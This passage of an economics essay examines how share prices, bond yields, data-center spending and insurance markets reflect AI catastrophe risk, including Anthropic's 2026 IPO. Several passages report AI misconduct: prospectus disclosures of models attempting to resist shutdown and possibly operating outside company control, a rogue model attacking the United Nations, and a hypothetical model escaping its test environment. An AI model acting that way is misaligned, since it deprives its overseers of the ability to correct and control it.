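Faster growth can therefore lower share prices, raise them or leave them alone, and economists disagree about σ. (Chow and colleagues' appendix gives the condition the wrong way round, perhaps because σ stood for the inverse number in the main post.)

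Extinction risk raises r but does not change g. With σ = 1, a 1% yearly chance of extinction lowers the ratio from 25 to 20. For a company whose dividends grow faster, so that r − g is only 2%, the ratio falls proportionally more, from 50 to 33, because more of the company's expected payments lie far in the future. But a one-point rise in real rates for any other reason would have the same effect on both ratios.

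Even if AI goes well, current shareholders may not get the profits. Chow and colleagues point out that OpenAI had promised to cap its investors' returns, and that a government might nationalize a company that built transformative AI. The gains could also go to companies whose shares the public can't buy. In 2023, an investor who expected OpenAI to build transformative AI within a year couldn't bid up its share price, because the shares weren't publicly traded. This is less of a problem now that Anthropic and its rival SpaceX have listed their shares, though OpenAI is still private.

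One reader of the appendix suggested comparing AI shares with other shares, since a change in the discount rate affects both. Another replied that nobody knows what an AI company would be worth without the prospect of transformative AI. A further difficulty is that investors might pay more for AI shares because they are afraid of AI.

### AI shares as protection against AI

Someone who expects to lose their job to AI could buy shares in the companies that would profit. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models share prices using this idea. In the model, each year brings a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in what AI can produce. If it happens, total consumption rises by 50%, but the typical household's share of it halves as income moves to the owners of private AI companies. The household then consumes 75% of what it did before (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75).

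Chen assumes, like Barro, that marginal utility is inversely proportional to the fourth power of consumption. A dollar is therefore worth about 3.2 times as much to the household after a singularity as in an ordinary year. Listed AI companies' portion of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%. Because total dividends also grow by half, AI companies' dividends rise to 3.2 times their earlier level when the household most needs money, while other companies' dividends rise to only 1.2 times theirs.

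Under the standard price formula, a share is worth next year's dividend plus next year's price, averaged over three futures and weighted by how much the household values money in each. In an ordinary year, dividends grow by 2%. In a singularity that people survive, AI shares count for about ten times as much as in an ordinary year (3.2 × 3.2) and other shares for about four times as much (3.2 × 1.2). In an extinction, both count for nothing.

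| Yearly chance of singularity | Chance that a singularity kills everyone | Price-dividend ratio, other shares | Price-dividend ratio, AI shares | AI ratio divided by other ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 9.8 | 10.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 11.1 | 15.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 10.6 | 13.8 | 1.3 |
| 0.8% | 0% | 12.3 | 21.2 | 1.7 |
| 1.0% | 0% | 13.3 | 26.5 | 2.0 |
| 1.0% | 10% | 12.6 | 23.2 | 1.8 |
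| 1.0% | 20% | 12.0 | 20.5 | 1.7 |

With no chance of a singularity, both ratios would be about 9.5. A 1% yearly chance of a disaster for the typical household almost triples the price of AI shares and even raises the price of other shares. Extinction risk lowers the price of AI shares, because in some futures where they would have paid well, nobody is alive to collect.

The two effects are almost impossible to separate using prices. A 0.8% yearly chance of a singularity that kills nobody gives nearly the same two ratios as a 1% yearly chance of a singularity with a 20% chance of killing everyone. The yearly risk of extinction is zero in the first case and 0.2% in the second.

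Expected government help also lowers the price of AI shares. Suppose the household starts with 70% of total consumption, and the government would take 10% of what AI owners consume after a singularity and pass on 95% of it to the household. In Chen's model, the household's consumption would then fall by 12% instead of 25%, and a dollar would be worth only 1.7 times as much as usual. AI shares would get cheaper because people had less to fear, but the drop might well be mistaken for a loss of confidence in AI.

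As evidence, Chen notes that the Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. Chen accepts that part of this reflects faster growth in earnings, and that the S&P 500 also contains many AI companies. But people who buy a share for protection also accept a lower return on it, as they do with insurance. With a 1% chance of a singularity and no extinction risk, AI shares in the model return about 5.8% in an ordinary year and other shares about 9.7%. The Nasdaq did better than the S&P 500, so the model fits only if the fear of AI grew over the decade and pushed prices up, and rising profit forecasts are a simpler explanation.

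The model also predicts that most of the premium would disappear if households could buy the private AI companies. If that is right, each listing of a large AI company should make existing AI shares slightly less valuable as protection. But much of the future wealth may belong to companies that don't exist yet, which no one can buy.

AI agents generated most of the paper. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote a page-and-a-half outline and 25 tests. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then drafted and revised the text until it passed most of the tests, which twice caught invented data in the opening figure. Chen chose the best of five drafts and fixed a few errors by hand. Chen warns in the preface that one proposition, about when households would try to block AI development, is wrong as written because it should have left out extinction risk.

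That error does not affect the price-dividend ratios, but the simplified formula in the text can be far off. It assumes that a singularity leaves the ratio for AI shares unchanged. With a 1% yearly chance of a singularity, it gives a ratio of about 76, while the exact figure is 26.5. I find the mechanism plausible, but the numbers much less so.

### What spending on data centers implies

Companies' spending is another sign of what they expect from AI. The five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and planned to spend about twice that in 2026. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter argue that spending this much risks bankruptcy unless profits grow to match, so the companies must expect that growth.

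Wachter and Wachter's model assumes that companies keep building data centers until one more would add nothing to profits, and that the AI industry occasionally has a sudden boom in productivity. In the model, the investment projected through 2027 is justified only if one boom multiplies the industry's productivity by about 2.7. They then assume a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in each of 2028 and 2029. That gives a 25% chance of no further boom, a 50% chance of one and a 25% chance of two.

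Across these scenarios, AI adds 5 to 58 percentage points to total economic growth by 2030 and makes up 8% to 39% of the economy. For comparison, Wachter and Wachter cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years.

The spending is better evidence for the size of a boom than for the range of outcomes. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% probability to fit forecasts from the industry, which has an interest in making high forecasts. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a summary of the study, adds that the results depend on assumptions about market power. Companies may also build partly because they fear losing to a rival, in which case they would overspend even if their forecasts were modest.

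The model includes a large risk that the booms don't come, and investors demand higher returns for bearing it, which raises the equity premium by about three percentage points. The model has no direct bearing on extinction. A company that feared extinction would have little reason to spend less on chips that wear out in five years, because a 1% yearly chance of extinction lowers the value of five equal yearly payments by about 3%, which is trivial compared with the uncertainty about how much customers will pay.

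### Losses that shareholders do not bear

Limited liability means shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 trillion of harm. Society's expected loss is $200 billion a year (1% of $20 trillion), while the shareholders' is at most $10 billion (1% of $1 trillion). The shareholders' expected loss is even smaller if the victims can't prove who harmed them or if the government pays.

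The danger can still lower the share price. In the earlier example with a price-dividend ratio of 25, a 1% yearly chance that the company is wiped out would reduce its value by a fifth. But the reduction is the same whether the harm is $1 trillion, $20 trillion or more, so the price contains almost no information about how bad the disaster would be.

Limited liability also makes some precautions bad for shareholders. If a safety measure costs $20 billion a year and halves the risk, it saves society an expected $100 billion a year but shareholders at most $5 billion, so the share price should fall when the company adopts it. Anthropic acknowledged a version of this problem in its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before first selling shares to the public. It warned that the return on its safety spending was unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may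 pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026).

A dangerous decision can even raise the share price. Suppose the same company, worth $1 trillion, trains a model that has a 90% chance of increasing its value to $1.3 trillion and a 10% chance of causing the $20 trillion disaster. The shares are now worth 0.9 × $1.3 trillion, or $1.17 trillion, so they should rise 17%, even though the expected harm is $2 trillion.

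Many shareholders have more at stake than this arithmetic suggests. A pension fund that owns shares in every listed company would also lose money on its shares in banks, shops and airlines. That gives it a reason to vote for caution, but not to sell its AI shares, since selling them would not protect the rest of the fund. The danger would lower the share prices of the other companies, where its effect is hard to distinguish from that of any other bad news.

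Even if shareholders had to pay for all the harm a company caused, the share price would leave out harms that never reduce dividends. Suppose banks, hospitals and government offices gradually let an AI system make their decisions. It works well and saves money, but after ten years nobody understands the decisions or could go back to making them. People have lost control over much of their lives, but the company that sells the system has earned more every year, so its share price would give investors no warning of that loss.

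Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning that its models write a growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". Anthropic says misbehaving models could undermine that work or end up operating outside the company's control. Until that happens, handing the work to the models saves time and money. Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that AI could "concentrate power and wealth" within and between countries. That would be very bad for most people, but a company that gained some of the power would probably be worth more.

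### Anthropic's flotation

In September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI laboratories were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. Hoffman and Goswami (2026) wondered in *How do you price the end of the world?* how bankers would describe such a danger to investors, and Anthropic answered the next month.

Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the length of Anthropic's risk factors at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when it went public.

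The best-known sentence in Anthropic's prospectus refers to concerns, inside and outside the company, that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. This is more cautious than the headlines about it. The company also discloses that its models have shown "attempts to resist shutdown" in tests, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company plays down the danger and mostly treats misalignment as an ordinary business problem. The prospectus gives no probability for a catastrophe, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%, as Nolan notes.

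Investors were not put off, and Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, above the range it had proposed. Trading began the next day. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the sum raised at a record $81.3 billion. Anthropic (2026) announced a larger total on November 20, after its banks used their right to buy extra shares.

| Sale at $83 a share | Shares | Proceeds |
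|---|---|---|
| Initial offering | 980 million | $81.3 billion |
| Extra shares for the banks | 147 million | $12.2 billion |
| Private sale to seven companies | 313 million | $26.0 billion |
| Total | 1,440 million | $119.5 billion |

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, dropped to about $97 within half an hour and closed at $97.17, up 17% from the offer price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% that day.

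Reports of Anthropic's total value disagree. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) gives $1.5 trillion at the offer price, while *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives $1.3 trillion at a higher share price. The two figures must be based on different numbers of shares, probably because only one includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive later.

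We can't tell from the share price whether investors think a catastrophe is very unlikely. Suppose a catastrophe would make the shares worthless. The price is then (1 − p) × V, where p is the chance of catastrophe and V is what the shares would be worth without that danger. The table shows the V that would justify the first day's closing price for different values of p.

| Chance of catastrophe | Value of a share without the danger |
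|---|---|
| 0% | $97.17 |
| 1% | $98.15 |
| 10% | $107.97 |
| 25% | $129.56 |

Nobody knows V to within 10%, or probably even to within 50%. The price fell 13% in the first half hour without any news of a catastrophe. Mowshowitz says that a disappointing revenue figure in October lowered prediction markets' valuation of Anthropic by about 4%. He also estimates that the company has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. If customers don't pay enough to cover that, shareholders could lose everything even if no model misbehaves.

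Even this equation overstates how much of the risk the price reflects, because it assumes that investors could escape the catastrophe by holding something else. An investor who agreed with Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% would have no reason to prefer a government bond, which extinction would make just as worthless. Investors who bought the shares after reading the warning may therefore have believed it, and were not necessarily reckless.

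The price should be more sensitive to a disaster that ruins Anthropic but spares other companies. However, Anthropic's unusual structure makes its price harder to interpret. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests with its stated mission and the interests of the people it affects, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust with no financial stake can choose most of the directors, and the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. When trading opened, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that systems are safe. A low price could therefore mean that investors fear a disaster, or that they expect Anthropic to give up profits to prevent one.

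Some of the buyers also had other reasons to invest. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft and a unit of the chipmaker TSMC bought the $26 billion of shares in the private sale. Several of them sell chips or computing power to AI companies, so they could profit from Anthropic's growth even if $83 a share was too much.

### Share prices after safety incidents

A change in price after an incident is easier to interpret than the price itself, because most of V stays the same from one day to the next. If investors raise their estimate of a one-time danger by one percentage point, the shares should fall by about 1%, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary price movements. If they instead decide that the yearly chance of ruin has permanently risen by one percentage point, the shares could fall by 20%, as in the example with a ratio of 25.

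But an incident also carries other information. A model that breaks out of its test environment is dangerous but also very capable, and customers may pay for the capability. Rivals could gain if buyers switch to them, or lose if the public turns against the whole industry. Anthropic warns investors about the second outcome in a passage that Ortutay quotes, which says that a serious incident involving "any frontier AI" could bring a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses".

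Share prices in autumn 2026 can't settle whether investors were pricing in catastrophic AI risk, because too much else was happening. Shares fell on September 28 after a rogue OpenAI model attacked the United Nations, but investors were also worried about war. Anthropic went public during a week of outages at American banks and airlines, which the White House was starting to attribute to rogue AI, according to a Fortune headline. American share indexes were at seven-month lows on the first day of trading, Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, yet Anthropic closed well above its offer price. The outages may have hurt both the market and Anthropic's share price, but a single day with no earlier trading history can't show either effect.

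The clearest reaction is still the jump in cybersecurity shares on September 14, after Amodei warned about swarms of AI agents. Investors seem to have taken the warning seriously enough to expect companies to spend more on cybersecurity, so they were pricing a danger that companies would survive and pay to prevent.

Now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, researchers can compare how its share price and those of other AI companies move after an incident. If one of Anthropic's models caused damage and only its shares fell, investors would probably be worried about lawsuits and lost customers. If all AI shares fell together, the cause could be new rules, weaker demand or a greater danger from AI, and researchers would need other evidence to tell which.

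## Whether traders can profit from correcting a price that ignores extinction

A trader who thinks a company's shares are too expensive can bet against them and collect when the bad results come out. This doesn't work for someone who thinks long-term bonds are too expensive because humanity may die out, since they would not survive to collect. If nobody gains by correcting a price, it may stay wrong indefinitely.

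### The bet that nobody can collect

Jakob Graabak (2023), in *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, made this objection to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish on the Effective Altruism Forum. (EMH is the efficient market hypothesis and AGI is artificial general intelligence.) Graabak signed the post only as Jakob. Copenhagen Democracy Summit's *Jakob Graabak (Facilitator)* describes a former McKinsey Global Institute fellow who leads technology foresight at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The argument has four premises:

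1. Prices become accurate because informed people make money by trading on what they know.
2. A bet on extinction pays nothing that the winner can use.
3. A bet on higher interest rates can pay earlier, but only if many other people change their minds in time.
4. Without such bets, informed people can raise rates only by saving less, and there are too few of them to matter.

Graabak illustrates the second and third premises with a machine that will pay its owner $100 one day after transformative AI arrives. Nobody wants to own it on the last day, when money is about to become useless, so nobody will buy it the day before unless they hope to resell it to someone more foolish. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to the present. Graabak concludes that interest rates resemble "a poll of upper middle class consumers in the US and EU" more than a poll of the best-informed investors.

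Chow and colleagues had already answered a similar objection in the comments on their post. They argued that it would rule out every trade against a wrong price, because all such trades need the price to move eventually. But most assets eventually pay someone. If a share is too cheap, its last owner still gets the dividends, which gives earlier owners a reason to buy. A bet on extinction has no last owner who gets paid, so earlier owners lack that reason.

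The objection is weaker for a boom. Caleb Maresca, whose models of AI and interest rates appeared later, replied to Graabak that a rich person may still want to be richer than others. Investors would then bet on higher rates just before ordinary savers reacted, other investors would bet just before them, and so on until rates rose today. Graabak answered that if money keeps its value after a boom, people have no reason to save less. Both effects could be partly present, because a dollar could keep some of its value after a boom, whereas it would lose all of it after extinction.

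A trader who expects extinction can't usually raise money to spend beforehand by short selling bonds. A short seller borrows a bond, sells it and must return it later, but in practice the broker keeps the money from the sale as collateral. The trader can either find a loan that provides spendable cash or bet that bond prices will fall early enough to enjoy the profit.

### Borrowing and spending now

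The first trade, borrowing, is worthwhile even if nobody else changes their mind. In an example from Chow and colleagues, someone believes there is a 50% chance of extinction next year and can borrow at a real interest rate of zero. A $10 loan will cost this person $5 on average, because there may be nobody left to repay. Borrowing remains attractive until the interest rate reaches 100%.

The gain is much smaller at the probabilities of extinction that most worried people give. Suppose someone has $2 million to spend over 40 years and thinks extinction may come at the end of year ten. The real interest rate is zero, and marginal utility is inversely proportional to consumption. The last column of the table shows the permanent raise that would be worth as much to this person as switching from spending $50,000 a year to the best spending plan.

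| Chance of extinction | Best spending per year, years 1–10 | Best spending per year, years 11–40 | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $54,100 | $48,600 | About $50 a year |
| 25% | $61,500 | $46,200 | About $430 a year |
| 50% | $80,000 | $40,000 | About $2,800 a year |

At 10%, the gain would barely cover the fee for an hour with a financial adviser, so people who take the danger seriously could reasonably leave their savings alone.

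People without savings have to borrow, and the interest can easily cost more than they gain. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years justifies paying only about one percentage point more than the rate they would otherwise accept. Credit cards charge far more than that. Mortgage rates come closer, and the researcher Carl Shulman, replying to Graabak, said that investors who expect transformative AI soon like cheap 30-year mortgages. But banks base the size of a mortgage on the house and the borrower's income, so people can't borrow more just because they are more worried about extinction.

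Charitable foundations face fewer limits than individuals. One person can enjoy only so much spending, but there is no natural limit to how much good a foundation's money could do. Chow and colleagues suggest that foundations borrow to pay for AI safety research, and a foundation with an endowment can also spend it faster. If the research succeeds, the foundation will still be around to repay the loan.

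None of this would move interest rates much. Graabak notes that the world saves a quarter to a third of its output each year, or roughly $25 trillion to $33 trillion if output is $100 trillion. If ten million people each spent an extra $10,000 a year, they would reduce that saving by 0.3% to 0.4%. A billionaire would have to spend an extra $100 billion a year to have the same effect.

### Betting against long bonds

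The second trade can pay much more, but it depends on other investors pushing yields up. Take a bond that makes a single inflation-adjusted payment in 30 years. At a real yield of 3%, each dollar of that payment costs 1/1.03³⁰, or 41 cents. If the yield rose to 4%, the price would fall to 31 cents, and a trader who sold the bond short just before the rise would gain about 25%.

If the yield stays at 3%, the trader loses money every year, because the bond gains value faster than the cash from selling it. The table shows the results of a $100 short sale, assuming the cash earns 1.5% a year after inflation and the bond-borrowing fee.

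| Years since the sale | Result if the yield is still 3% | Result if the yield has just risen to 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | +$25 |
| 1 | −$1.50 | +$24 |
| 5 | −$8 | +$17 |
| 10 | −$18 | +$5 |
| 15 | −$31 | −$10 |

After about 12 years, the trader loses money even if the yield then rises to 4%, because the cost of waiting has grown and the price of a bond closer to its final payment changes less when yields change. If the yield instead falls to 2% just after the sale, the loss is 34%.

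Anyone who made this bet when Chow and colleagues published their post has done well so far. By August 2026, the rise in the 30-year real yield had cut the inflation-adjusted value of such a bond by roughly a quarter. But if Halperin is right about what caused that rise, little of the profit came from correcting a forecast about AI.

The bet on rising yields could also fail because visible danger from AI might push yields down. The bet pays off only if other people notice the danger early enough and respond by saving less. If an AI system attacked banks and power grids, investors who expected to survive would probably buy government bonds for safety. Yields would then fall, and the trader could go bankrupt even if extinction followed soon after.

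Chow and colleagues estimated that at least $1 trillion was at stake in U.S. Treasuries alone. Private investors held about $17 trillion of them, and a one-percentage-point rise in yields would reduce their value by about 4%. A three-point rise, roughly what the 2023 model gave for Cotra's forecast of AI progress, would therefore reduce it by 12%, or $2.04 trillion. Bonds with more than ten years to maturity would account for 55% of that loss, or about $1.12 trillion, which Chow and colleagues rounded down to $1 trillion.

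This is how much bondholders would lose if yields rose by three points, which is much more than traders could expect to earn. The estimate leaves out the chance that yields don't rise and the cost of waiting. Traders who tried to short nearly the whole market would also push prices down before they finished. The rule behind the estimate overstates losses when yields rise a lot, as Chow and colleagues acknowledge. They put the loss on a fund of long inflation-linked bonds at 60%, but a 20-year bond with a single payment would lose only 44% if its yield rose from 1.6% to 4.6%.

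Chow and colleagues also accept that the market might never correct if misaligned AI killed everyone overnight. They argue that someone who refuses the bet for this reason must expect a very sudden catastrophe and have little faith in markets. But the catastrophe doesn't need to be that sudden. If prices corrected only a month before the end, traders would have almost no time to spend their profits, so they would gain little from having recognized the danger earlier.

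### Why professional investors may stay away

Even in ordinary markets, informed traders can't remove every pricing error. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that if prices already reflected everything worth knowing, nobody could earn back the cost of research, so nobody would do it. Prices must therefore stay wrong by enough for traders to recoup what they spend on research.

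Suppose a team that costs $1 million a year concludes that certain long bonds are 10% too expensive, and sells $100 million of them short. If holding the position costs 1.5% a year, the team spends $2.5 million a year. It will gain $10 million if the market comes to agree, so the bet is worthwhile only if the chance of that is at least 25% each year. If the chance is 5%, the team should study something else, because it would expect to lose $2 million a year on the bet.

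This obstacle is reduced because much of the information about AI risk is free. Researchers publish it for reasons unrelated to bond trading, including concern for their own survival. Investors still have to judge whether the information is right. Halperin says in Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)* that people who do such work should expect to be paid for it, but traders who bet on extinction can't count on being paid.

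Impatient clients can also prevent a fund manager from profiting, even when the manager knows that a price is wrong, as Shleifer and Vishny showed in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997). Clients can't check the manager's reasoning, so they look at recent returns. If the price moves further in the wrong direction, the fund loses money and clients withdraw, just when the bet has become more attractive.

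Suppose a fund with $100 million sells $200 million of the 30-year bonds short at a yield of 3%, and the yield falls to 2.5%. The fund loses $31 million. Clients withdraw half of the remaining $69 million, and the manager has to buy back half the bonds, which pushes their price higher. A rise in the yield to 4% would now reduce the bond's price by 35% instead of 25%, but the fund can bet only half as much on it.

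A manager who trades against a wrong price can usually hope that events will eventually show who was right. But if the manager's claim is that extinction risk is 1% a year, clients can see the losses on the trade and have no way to check the claim, because they would expect to survive another year whether the manager is right or wrong.

Halperin agrees in the interview with the Future of Life Institute that markets are worse at correcting errors when the trades take a long time to pay off. His example is a presidential election four years away, where hopeless candidates can keep surprisingly high odds because few people want to tie up their money for so long. He also told the Mercatus Center that share prices depend on payments 10 or 20 years ahead on average, so investors have to think about the distant future. But while they wait, those investors receive dividends and regular reports on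 whether they were right.

People who expect transformative AI soon also have a better use for their money than betting on interest rates. Shulman said in reply to Graabak that many of them were betting on AI shares instead because the returns were higher. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose arguments with Halperin inspired the 2023 post, started a hedge fund based on his forecasts. It reportedly had $1.5 billion and a 47% return by the time of Halperin's Future of Life Institute interview. Halperin says Aschenbrenner expects interest rates to rise too, but the fund's $1.5 billion is less than 0.01% of the $17 trillion in Treasuries.

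### Can savers move rates without speculators?

Prices may correct without speculators. In the theory behind the 2023 post, interest rates rise because people who fear extinction save less for their own benefit. Chow and colleagues add that asset prices roughly reflect an average of investors' beliefs, weighted by wealth. Graabak's count of tens of millions of people therefore matters less, because a much smaller number of rich savers could have the same effect.

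In a simple model where marginal utility is inversely proportional to consumption and people can borrow from one another freely, the price of a safe bond is the wealth-weighted average of what different people would pay for it. If people with 10% of all wealth see a 50% chance of extinction within ten years and everyone else sees none, a ten-year bond loses 5% of its value. Its real yield rises by about half a percentage point, the same as if everyone saw a 5% chance.

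Interest rates can therefore reflect fear of extinction without any speculation, but informed people gain no extra influence over them. In an ordinary market, traders who are right become richer and can make larger bets. Here, the people who fear extinction borrow from those who don't. If humanity survives the ten years, the borrowers have to repay, and their share of wealth drops from 10% to about 5%. They lose influence in every future that still has a market, even if their 50% estimate of extinction risk was correct.

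If households are shortsighted, Chow and colleagues' argument again depends on speculators to correct the price, and speculators who fear extinction have little to gain from doing so. They don't even need to sell their own long bonds, since other people will keep buying them at the usual price until extinction.

Borrowing by companies could raise rates too, as Graabak acknowledges, but that would look much the same if nobody feared extinction.

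### Tyler Cowen's challenge

In *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?*, the economist Tyler Cowen recommended the 2023 essay to readers of the blog Marginal Revolution. Cowen has since often asked people who expect AI to destroy humanity whether they are "short the market". The implication is that those who aren't may not believe what they say.

For most people who fear extinction from AI, shorting shares would be a bad bet even if their fear is sincere. If shares earn four percentage points a year more than cash and nothing goes wrong, someone who shorts $100 of shares will lose about $4 in the first year and more than $40 over ten years. If this person sees a 10% chance of extinction in those ten years, and is sure that shares would halve early enough beforehand to spend the winnings, that adds an expected gain of only about $5. Many people who fear AI also expect it to be very profitable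 first, which is a reason to own shares.

A fairer challenge would ask whether believers save less or borrow more. Even then, someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction within ten years gains so little by changing plans that doing nothing is weak evidence of insincerity. Someone who claims to see a 50% chance should be spending or giving away much more than other people with the same wealth, and it is reasonable to ask why if they aren't. It is also fair to challenge people who expect clear warnings years ahead to bet, because they should expect prices to move while money is still useful. At least one believer has made such a bet. Chow and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote publicly about betting against 30-year government bonds.

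### Catastrophes that people survive

Most of Graabak's argument fails if people survive the disaster. According to comments on Chow and colleagues' post, some people who followed the coronavirus closely in early 2020 bought put options before the February crash and made large profits. The options paid off within weeks, so the buyers didn't need to persuade anyone that they were right.

| Premise | Extinction | A catastrophe that people survive |
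|---|---|---|
| The winner can't use the payout | True, except for profits taken early | False if the other side can pay, and money may be worth more than usual |
| A trader can profit only if others change their minds in time | True | False if the contract lasts long enough, because the disaster itself triggers payment |
| Informed people can move rates only by saving less | Largely true | False, because they can also profit by buying protection, and fear may make them save more |

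Holding a bet until it pays off is still expensive. Michael Burry, a fund manager who began betting against American mortgages in 2005, had to stop clients from withdrawing their money before the bet paid off in 2007. He also needed the banks on the other side to be able to pay, as would a trader betting on an AI disaster. If the disaster wiped out financial records or bankrupted every large bank, a trader who survived and won the bet might still get nothing.

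## Insurance, catastrophe bonds and prediction markets for AI disasters

Share and bond prices mix the danger from AI with everything else that affects companies and governments. A contract written for one kind of AI disaster could avoid this problem. But its price is a usable forecast only if both sides can recognize the event that triggers payment, the payer still has the money, someone is alive to receive it, and there is enough trading for the price to reflect more than one person's guess. Car insurance meets all these conditions. A contract on human extinction leaves nobody to be paid, and contracts on smaller AI disasters mostly lack an agreed trigger.

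### Premiums and correlated losses

An insurance premium has to cover expected claims, running costs and a return for the investors whose capital pays any claims above the expected amount. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $10 million because of a faulty AI agent. It expects ten claims a year, or $100 million. If the failures are independent, there will almost never be more than 20 claims, so another $100 million of capital is enough. If investors want 8% a year for risking that capital, each company pays about $108,000 a year, plus a share of running costs.

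If all 1,000 agents used the same AI model and would fail together, average claims would still be $100 million a year, but in a bad year the insurer would owe $10 billion. It would need $9.9 billion of extra capital, which would raise each company's premium to about $890,000. Someone who divided this premium by the $10 million payout would conclude that each company had almost a 9% chance of a loss, when the true chance is 1%.

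The AI industry is closer to the second case. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. They add that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so past insurance claims quickly become a poor guide to future ones. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from a larger market for AI insurance, but neither point depends on that interest.

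### How insurers treated AI in 2025 and 2026

Insurers first covered AI without intending to. A general liability policy that covers injuries to a company's customers also covers such injuries when the company's AI causes them, unless the policy excludes them. Insurers call this silent coverage. They charged nothing extra for it, so their premiums didn't reflect any forecast about AI.

In late 2025, the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks from corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. WR Berkley's proposal covered any claim resulting from any use of AI. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* attributes the requests partly to fear of correlated losses.

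The Insurance Services Office, owned by the data company Verisk, writes standard wording for American insurance policies. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add three AI exclusions it wrote to general liability policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) includes Verisk's summary of them.

| Form | Losses from generative AI that it excludes |
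|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the cover for products and completed work |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes libel, so CG 40 48 mainly protects insurers from claims about what a chatbot writes. The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) removes this cover in one sentence, then defines generative AI as any machine-learning system that can create content such as text, images or code. Trout and colleagues point out that this definition doesn't distinguish a program that writes a paragraph and waits from an agent that carries out a long plan.

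Trout and colleagues reported in July 2026 that regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' AI exclusion forms. In November, Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most clients had not checked theirs. Some insurers have also added very broad exclusions to the policies that protect company directors, though *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) says these are not yet standard. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

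Other insurers now sell the missing cover separately, in specialist policies that pay up to $50 million for losses from false AI output, data leaks and copyright claims. Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest users will need 10 to 100 times as much.

An insurer's refusal to cover AI is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Insurers exclude some very rare events, such as nuclear accidents in home policies, and cover common ones such as car crashes. They exclude a risk when they can't find a price at which they want to sell cover, perhaps because they can't estimate the losses or because too many clients might claim at once. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply both to a chatbot that promised the wrong refund and to an AI that shut down a power grid.

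The price of the new specialist cover is more informative, but mainly about small losses. If an insurer charges $1 million a year for a $50 million policy and expects at least to break even, it must think the yearly chance of a full payout is at most 2%. But most of the premium may be for ordinary mistakes, and the insurer owes the same $50 million whether the damage is $50 million or $50 billion. It also has little reason to charge for a disaster that would bankrupt it anyway, just as shareholders with limited liability have little reason to care how far a loss exceeds the company's value.

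### Compulsory cover and the nuclear precedent

A government could create a larger market by requiring AI developers to buy insurance. Most proposals borrow from nuclear power. American utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), and Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The act made reactor operators strictly liable, so victims do not have to prove negligence, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026). In return, it capped their liability at the amount of insurance available to the industry, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025).

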